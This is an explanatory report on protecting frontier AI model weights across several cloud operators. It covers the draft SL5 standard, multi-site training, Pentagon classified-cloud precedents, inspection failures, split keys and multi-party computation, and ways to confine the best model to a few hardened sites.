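These rules apply to each facility, regardless of who runs it. Two AWS data centers in different states would need separate enclaves, just as an AWS data center and a Google data center would. A lab could therefore use several operators and still follow the draft, provided every site met every rule.

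The separation between enclaves also has a gap, because all of them can receive code from the outer network. A harmful update that passed testing and got a valid signature could reach every enclave. Any data it sent out would arrive first in the outer network, where a thief could combine pieces from several enclaves but would still need a way to get them out of that network. That extra step makes the draft's caps stronger than a cap on a link straight to the internet.

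#### The same building and staff rules everywhere

Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the US government's standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio signals, because the signals electronic equipment gives off can reveal what it is processing. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. The racks that process protected models need their own shielding. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones in these areas.

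The staff rules could be even harder for an operator to follow. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without a cleared escort, and at least two of them have to be present at all times. Someone has to log what everyone else does, including vendors. An operator's technicians would therefore need either the lab's highest clearance or an escort every time they replaced a part. The lab has to rescreen people at this level every 13 months, and a lab using five operators would have five groups of technicians to vet.

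Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, because companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. In the *Security* talk, Thiergart added that US government clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If the government took on vetting, it would have to cover the operators' staff as well as the labs'.

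It is also unclear who would certify a rented building. Under the draft, a chief security officer or a site security manager approves each facility, but at a rented site that manager might work for the operator and would be approving the employer's own building. Thiergart and colleagues question whether private companies should certify themselves at all. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *open questions* also leaves undecided whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a rack is enough, a lab could put an enclave in a data center that also serves other customers. If the enclave needs its own building, the lab needs a single-tenant site, or at least a separate building on a shared site.

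Contracts have to extend the rules to an operator's subcontractors and their suppliers. An operator that rents its machines from another company could not agree to the lab's requirements unless that company accepted them too. Under the draft, labs should also require security features in their contracts for buying accelerators, years before the chips exist. A lab that rents its machines doesn't buy the chips, so it would have to persuade each operator to demand these features from the manufacturer.

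#### Two encryptors and two clouds

Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to use a diverse set of suppliers where feasible, so that a lab isn't left without a critical part when one supplier fails, and so that one corrupted product doesn't compromise everything. They don't intend this as an argument for using more clouds.

They apply the idea most strictly to the links between facilities in the outer network. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, following a US National Security Agency principle called the "Rule of Two". All traffic passes through both devices, so if one has a secret flaw, the other still protects the data.

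If two clouds each hold a full copy of a model, a thief has to defeat the security of only one of them. Two encryptors in series on a link force a thief to defeat both, but they also make the link less reliable, because it stops if either one fails. The Task Force has not yet decided how to provide backups.

Using different suppliers also makes a system more complicated. In the *Security* talk, Thiergart argued that labs need to simplify their systems radically to reach SL5, because complexity gives attackers more to exploit. Inside a weight enclave, only code that the lab has tested and signed may run, and nobody may write code interactively. A lab that used Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google chips would have to test four sets of software.

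#### No place for outside customers

The draft is mainly meant for a lab close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The draft bars public access to anything on the outer network, so it provides no way to serve a protected model to ordinary customers. The lab chooses which models to protect and could still sell access to weaker ones through ordinary clouds.

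A model without outside customers doesn't need to be on sale in every large cloud, which removes one of the main reasons for using many operators. The lab might still need several sites for computing power, and the draft's requirements cause the most difficulty in that case.

### Training one model at several sites

When a lab trains a large model, groups of chips work on different pieces of data at the same time. In each step, every group computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one number for each weight it is training. The groups combine their gradients and update the weights before the next step, so they all keep training the same model.

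A full gradient can be about as large as the model, so sending one for a 1-terabyte model over a link capped at 1 megabit per second could take about 93 days. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the groups need to combine their work 8,640 times a day. A courier who delivered a 1-terabyte drive every day would move data at an average of about 93 megabits per second, far faster than the capped link, but would allow only one exchange a day.

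Some training methods let each site work alone for many steps before combining the results, and engineers can also compress the gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that enclaves at different facilities could do this separately and exchange their gradients once a day on drives. The sites would spend most of the day training slightly different versions of the model, and nobody knows how well this would work for a frontier model.

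The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. If nobody can, the rule about physical media would probably, according to the draft, severely constrain training across several sites or rule it out. The draft includes a request for evidence about the links and for ideas on how to train with drives.

The rule affects a single training run that is too large for one facility. It wouldn't stop a lab from training one model at AWS and another at Google, or from training a model at one site and moving the finished weights to another. A lab under this rule would therefore prefer one very large site to several medium-sized ones with the same total capacity. OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio would suit the rule much better than ten 1-gigawatt sites. But a lab that takes capacity wherever it can find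 power may not have that choice.

### How present sites compare

No lab or operator publishes enough to show which benchmark each of its sites meets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It found that the standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not designed for AI training. That leaves labs and operators to treat their sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own rules. If each of a lab's operators improvises, the lab has no common standard for comparing them.

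One gap is in monitoring traffic. Ordinary security tools inspect data as it enters and leaves a data center, but most data in a training cluster moves between chips, often too fast for those tools. Checkpoints are another gap, because each one is a portable copy of the model and current standards don't adequately cover how to protect them. Few standards require shielding against stray signals unless the site handles classified information.

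The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends treating the systems that manage servers and install firmware as among the most sensitive on the site, because an intruder there could spread through a whole cluster. Its analysis covers only the simplest case, a training site with one owner and one tenant. The foundation expects more complicated ownership, which most of the labs' rented sites have, to make sites harder to secure.

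Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes newer rules from ETSI, a European standards body, for platforms that host AI models. The rules require encryption, secure startup, separate keys for each customer and isolation between customers who share an accelerator. They are sensible for a commercial cloud but fall well short of RAND's top levels, because RAND doesn't let a lab share the machines that hold its weights at SL3 and above.

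Anthropic says it limits outgoing data and requires a second employee to approve access to weights, which resembles measures from SL3 and SL4. However, AWS serves Claude from many ordinary commercial regions, and RAND's SL3 benchmark is closer to GovCloud. The draft SL5 standard requires encryption on every link between chips, which the Hopper GPUs at Colossus 1 don't provide in their eight-GPU protected mode. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has published evidence that Colossus 1 has the shielding, escorts or output caps that the top levels require.

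RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders, which suggests that the leading labs have not fully met even SL3.

Outside estimates broadly agree with this, but they are few and aging. Thiergart's estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3 dates from May 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI added most of their newer operators. In the same *Security* talk, Thiergart said some frontier labs seemed to be at a much lower level and researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which RAND forbids at SL2. Thiergart's estimate also describes labs as a whole rather than the separate sites that hold a particular model.

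The labs may have improved since then, but their attackers have too. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help adversaries with fewer resources. A lab that keeps the same defenses could therefore become less secure, because a measure that stopped a criminal group in 2024 might not stop the same group with a capable model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice doesn't reach SL5. The institute, which hosts the Task Force, thinks labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes. Part of the delay is that labs can't add buildings, chips and staff at short notice, which is why Thiergart and colleagues wrote their first draft about these. OpenAI expects the first part of its Ohio campus by 2028, which is also the earliest the Task Force hopes to have SL5 within reach. If the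 builders leave out the shielding and separate entrances now, OpenAI will have to rebuild around machines it is already using to add them later.

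## Ways to use several operators and still protect the most capable models

Bringing every rented site up to RAND's top security levels would take years. In the meantime, a lab with several operators can limit what each one holds.

### Keeping the best model at a few sites

The simplest method is to sort models by how much harm their theft could do. The weights of the most capable models stay at one or a few well-defended sites, and smaller or older models can run wherever machines are available. In the earlier example of eight operators, if the lab keeps its best model at only one of them and uses the other seven for lesser models, the best model's yearly chance of theft falls from 14.9% to 2%.

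The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts models by risk and leaves lower-risk ones outside its weight enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar idea for a different reason. Countries that agreed to limit AI would have to monitor every running copy of a model, which looks more practical if the weights stay in the data center where they were trained and perhaps a few others.

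Labs don't publish which models run at which sites, so there is little evidence that they assign models to operators by capability. Azure's own machines don't host Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but that may be only because the Azure contract is so new. Google runs both, and AWS has run Fable. The clearest separation is before release, when a new model stays inside the lab. After that, customers usually want the best model most, so the lab has a strong reason to put it on every machine it can rent.

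Distance is a minor part of that reason. A request can cross an ocean and come back in a fraction of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to generate, so a hardened site could serve distant customers. But the site would need enough chips, and some customers have legal reasons to want the machines nearby. Anthropic says customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need infrastructure in their own region, the news site TechInformed reported.

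A more radical idea is to let the best model help with answers without writing them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes stricter egress limits for more capable models. A weaker "gateway" model would deal with the customer and write the text, and the strongest model would only answer its short questions. A yes-or-no answer takes a single bit. RAND's suggested SL4 limit for a 1-terabyte model allows only about 400 tokens of text a second, but the same link could instead carry ten-bit help for about 1,300 requests a second. The customer would get a worse product, because ten bits are enough to identify which of the weaker model's drafts is right, but not to supply a long program that it was unable to write.

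Sorting also depends on where the lab draws the line. A lab naturally ranks its models against its newest one, but a model that can help someone design a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. If the lab sends each former best model to all its operators, every dangerous model eventually reaches the weakest site. The delay helps if society uses it to prepare. A fixed threshold for danger would be safer, but more and more models would have to stay at the hardened sites. A stolen lesser model may also reveal design ideas that the lab used in its best one.

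### One standard for every operator

A lab could instead hold all its operators to the same rules and have one inspector check them. The US government has done something close to this for its own secrets. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to provide cloud services at every level of classification under one program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC).

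The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the program and sets most of the rules. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sorts information into Impact Levels. The highest, Level 6, covers information classified up to Secret. The intelligence agencies handle approval for anything above Secret. A cloud service needs two approvals. First, an accredited outside firm assesses the service, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. Then an official at the agency that wants to use the service must accept the remaining risk to that agency's data.

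Each authorization covers one service, so a company can't extend approval of one product to its others. If one company's software runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's building, DISA also applies the rules to all three and holds the company with the contract responsible. Providers must list every location where the data could be and give six months' notice of a change of ownership. A lab with similar terms would know when an operator was renting machines from someone else, and would have time to remove its weights before a new owner took over.

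At Level 6, the equipment must be dedicated to government work, in a building approved for classified information. The service's management systems must be inside the same closed environment, so the service has its own control plane. Customers normally connect through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. Federal agencies may share machines with one another, separated only by software, but not with anyone else. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart.

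All four companies have reached Level 6. Google was the last, as Breaking Defense's *Full house* (2024) reported shortly before Google reached it. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* shows that the intelligence agencies had already cleared a version of its isolated cloud for Secret and Top Secret work. The Pentagon gave its own approval for Secret work about a year later, as Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced. AWS and Oracle both advertise coverage of every classification level.

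| Operator | Secret (Impact Level 6) | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Authorized | Authorized |
| Microsoft | Authorized | In operation since 2021 |
| Oracle | Authorized by late 2024 | Advertised by Oracle |
| Google | Authorized in May 2025 | Authorized in April 2024 |

Four competitors can therefore meet the same demanding standard, but this takes a long time. Google took almost two and a half years after joining the program to reach Level 6, even though it had far more money and security staff than most of the GPU clouds that labs use.

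#### What the inspectors missed

A common standard works only if inspectors check compliance well, and in 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica found a serious failure. Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems on Azure Government, a less restricted cloud than Azure Government Secret. American "digital escorts" with clearances supervised them but often knew too little to judge what the engineers were doing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) accepted a security plan in which Microsoft disclosed that unscreened staff would get escorted access, but not that some of them were foreigners working abroad.

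Microsoft stopped the practice for Pentagon work, and the Pentagon banned vendors from using personnel based in China. Cloud providers must now log who escorted whom, the person's country of origin and the commands they ran, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). A lab could ask its operators for similar logs.

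The second case is more worrying for a lab that is already short of machines. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for the federal government, spent nearly five years reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft suite for sensitive but unclassified data. Reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypted data moving between servers. ProPublica reported in 2026 that they never got past the email component and wrote that they lacked confidence in the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, largely because so many agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by the product.

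Anthropic would face the same problem if an inspector failed a site running a large part of its service. It would have to turn customers away or accept the risk. An inspection can change the outcome much more easily before the weights arrive.

The assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the company under review hires and pays them. Two firms privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft, though one of them, Kratos, says it stands by its official assessment. A lab could avoid both problems by paying the inspector itself and requiring each operator by contract to give the inspector access. But if one inspector misses the same kind of flaw at every operator, the lab has a new common-cause failure.

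#### How far the comparison goes

Classified clouds are small next to frontier AI. Edwards (2026) reported in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* that the program's successor has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years, or about $2.2 billion a year on average. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a *month* at full capacity. Finding enough cleared technicians for sites of that size would be far harder than staffing a few government regions.

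Classified clouds also have a different purpose, because they serve a limited group of approved users on private networks. Their isolation would break down if any paying customer could connect. They also tend to offer fewer services than ordinary clouds. An Oracle executive told The Washington Times (2025) that the companies were working to offer more there "rather than just half our services".

Labs' models already run in government clouds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the company's Secret regions. In July 2026, AWS offered Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, which is not a Secret cloud (AWS, 2026). These government clouds mainly protect what officials type into the model. If ordinary regions hold the same weights or very similar ones, a thief can steal them from those regions instead.

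The Pentagon also doesn't have to put the same secret in all four clouds. Lt. Col. John Hall, who leads the program at DISA, told Breaking Defense that having four vendors lets an agency pick the right one for each job, prevents dependence on one company and keeps the vendors "honest". An agency can store its payroll in Oracle's cloud and its maps in Google's, so someone who steals from Oracle's cloud gets only the payroll. But Hall wants the clouds to work together more closely, which would weaken that separation.

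No equivalent standard exists for sites that hold frontier weights. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from a general federal catalogue of security controls and adding rules for AI. DISA built its cloud rules from the same catalogue, so the method has a precedent. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) looks for gaps and gives basic recommendations. Neither document provides for an inspector, and FedRAMP, with only about two dozen employees left, could not take on the job.

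### Sites built for one lab

A lab with its own site can get some of the classified clouds' advantages without a government program. Fluidstack's data centers for Anthropic in Texas and New York are examples of such sites. Because there are no other tenants, the lab and its partner can decide where the entrances go, which cables leave the building and who may repair the machines.

"Built for Anthropic" could also just mean that the cooling and networks suit its models. Neither company has published a security design for these sites. The lab still depends on the partner's staff, and it has to commit to a location years before it knows which model most needs protection.

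RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes much further, with a plan for sites that would run finished models at SL5. The plan divides each site into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a laser at one end of a glass fiber and a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. An intruder who sent a harmful command in through a diode would get no reply through it.

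A site that answers questions needs a way to send answers out, and weights could leave the same way, so the site also has to control what crosses between its parts. To do this, RAND relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input. The proof covers cases that testers would never think to try, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification or physical changes to the hardware. Proofs get much harder as a system grows, which gives RAND one reason to leave out every feature the site doesn't need.

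RAND says that such sites could use proven technology available today. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible, but the new claim is limited to sites with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND says these limits make such sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim has yet to be tested.

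Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* and described them more bluntly. To protect an AI data center from a state, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a security consultant, listed what it had to do and removed everything else. This left a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking and very few people, for users who could tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". If they are right, a common standard for ordinary clouds could raise the weakest operators to a decent level but could never get any operator to SL5.

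A site like this could run a long research task overnight. It would be a poor fit for a chatbot or for Anthropic's aim of continuous, unattended deployment, since every software change would have to go through the site's tight controls. Keeping people out also means broken chips stay in place longer, so the lab would need to buy spares.

RAND's SL5 benchmark includes a smaller version of the idea, a tamperproof module that nobody has built yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for developing one that leaves out general-purpose software and accepts only a few kinds of request. If it worked, a lab could place modules with several operators and worry much less about the security of the buildings around them. A frontier model would probably need many such modules, with secure links between them.

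### Splitting the key

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret among several parties so that none of them can learn it alone. Suppose the key to a lab's weights is the number 7. The lab picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives each of three operators one point on the line:

- Operator A gets the height at x = 1, which is 10.
- Operator B gets the height at x = 2, which is 13.
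- Operator C gets the height at x = 3, which is 16.

Any two points determine the line. A and B can work out that it rises by 3 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 7, which is the key. One point is not enough, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

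With this scheme, one operator can go offline without locking the lab out. If each operator has an independent 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance that at least two of the three are breached is about 0.12%. Splitting the key between two operators and requiring both shares would lower this to 0.04%, but losing either share would make the key unrecoverable.

Splitting a secret among several people has a good record for protecting keys. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a backup of its master key with a secret split among seven people in different countries, and any five of them can reconstruct the secret.

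But a split key does little to protect a model while it is running. To run the model, a machine has to collect the shares, rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. The operator of that machine can then access everything on it except what confidential computing can hide.

A split key is much more useful for a spare copy. A lab could run its best model at one operator and keep an encrypted copy at a second, with the key stored elsewhere. The second operator's machines would normally run lesser models. If the first site failed, the lab would release the key and load the best model at the second, which can take well under a minute with fast storage. For most of the year, a thief at the second operator would find only an encrypted copy of the best model.

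An attacker could break into the second operator early and then cause a failure at the first, so that the lab unlocks the backup. The lab should therefore treat a long outage as a possible attack and check the backup site before releasing the key. Customers would have to wait during this check.

### Splitting the model

The easiest way for two operators to run a model together without either having all of it is to split it between layers. One operator runs the first half of the layers and sends the intermediate results to the other, which runs the rest and sends back the next token. A model produces tokens one at a time, so every token needs a round trip. A round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes about 60 milliseconds, which limits each user to around 16 tokens a second.

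Software can guess several tokens ahead to save trips, but in a recent experiment over long-distance links, this produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step on average, which would raise the limit to about 20. Neighboring buildings would avoid most of the delay, but they might lose power together. The service would also stop whenever either operator failed, so the lab would lose the reliability it wanted from a second operator.

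Each operator can still read its own half. Half a model won't run properly, but it may save a thief a lot of training. An operator can also see what goes into and comes out of the missing half, and could train a replacement on that data. The intermediate results also reveal customers' data. In the same experiment, the first layers ran on a trusted device and the rest ran elsewhere. An attacker who saw what passed between them recovered about 59% of the tokens when the trusted device ran two layers, and about 35% when it ran eight.

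The alternative is to split every weight so that each operator holds numbers that look random. For example, the lab could split a weight of 7 into 3 for one operator and 4 for another, so that neither sees the 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, the first operator calculates 3 × 5 = 15 and the second calculates 4 × 5 = 20. Adding the results gives 35, the same as 7 × 5.

However, anyone who sees 5 go in and 35 come out can work out that the weight is 7. A real layer has millions of weights, so this takes more examples and more algebra, but heavy use of the model produces many examples. The operators therefore have to hide the inputs and results from each other too. They then need to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token. They also need to exchange messages for steps such as finding the largest number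 in a list.

This method is called multi-party computation. In 2023, a system named PUMA used three servers to run a small Llama model with 7 billion weights, taking about five minutes per token. One ordinary GPU can produce dozens of tokens a second with the same model, so the protected version was thousands of times slower. Later systems that use GPUs are much faster, but they are probably still far too slow to run a frontier model for the public. PUMA's protection also fails if any two of the three servers combine their data, which matters if one government can give orders to all the operators.

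So far, splitting works well for keys and stored copies, and badly for running models.

### What a lab loses with a single operator

A lab could avoid many of these complications by using one excellent operator. It would have fewer perimeters, one set of permissions and one security contract to enforce. But this would have several drawbacks, some of which also affect security.

Outages are the most visible drawback of relying on one operator. In October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted a large number of companies for most of a day. A lab could have kept running on AWS machines in other regions. In June 2025, a faulty update disrupted Google Cloud around the world for several hours, and using other regions would not have been enough. Spreading a model across one operator's regions therefore protects against regional failures, but a lab needs a second operator to protect against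 worldwide ones.

Using several operators can raise or lower prices. In 2026, the US Navy placed an order with each of the four clouds in the Pentagon's program and expected competition between them to improve prices. It also combined all its use of each cloud into one order because bigger orders earn bigger discounts, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy’s Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. A lab with one operator would get the largest discount on its first contract but have little leverage at renewal.

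A sole operator could also put its own computing needs ahead of the lab's, a risk Anthropic already warns investors about even though it uses three big cloud providers. A government or investor that wanted control of the lab would need to pressure only one company. The lab would also find it hard to insist on better security, for much the same reason that FedRAMP couldn't refuse GCC High. A lab that can move its work elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave when an operator fails an inspection.

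The Pentagon's experience supports using several suppliers even when secrecy matters a great deal. It originally planned to give the whole contract to one company, but canceled that plan in 2021 after long legal fights between the bidders and replaced it with the four-company program.

### Several suppliers, different weights

Most of these arguments are for having several suppliers. Very few of them require every supplier to hold the lab's best model. A lab with five operators could divide its work like this:

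| Operator | What it holds | What a thief there could get |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best model, at a dedicated site | The best model |
| B | Lesser models and a locked spare of the best one | Lesser models, and the best one only with the key |
| C | Lesser models for customers | Lesser models |
| D | Lesser models for customers | Lesser models |
| E | Small research models and data preparation | Research results and data |

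If each operator and the key to the spare have independent 2% yearly risks of compromise, the best model has about a 2.04% chance of being stolen in a year. Running it at all five operators would raise that to 9.6%. Both figures exclude the risk from the lab's own perimeter. Most of the remaining risk is at operator A, so the lab can focus its security budget there.

The plan works best if operator A also trains the model. Otherwise the training site holds readable weights too, and the lab has to defend both sites equally well. A shared deployment pipeline would reconnect the sites, so software changes for operator A need separate approval.

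Operator A also needs enough machines to meet the demand for the best model. A single operator could supply that many, since SpaceX may already receive about half of Anthropic's compute spending. But SpaceX also develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models. While machines are scarce, the operator with the most available capacity may be one that a lab would never choose to guard its best model.
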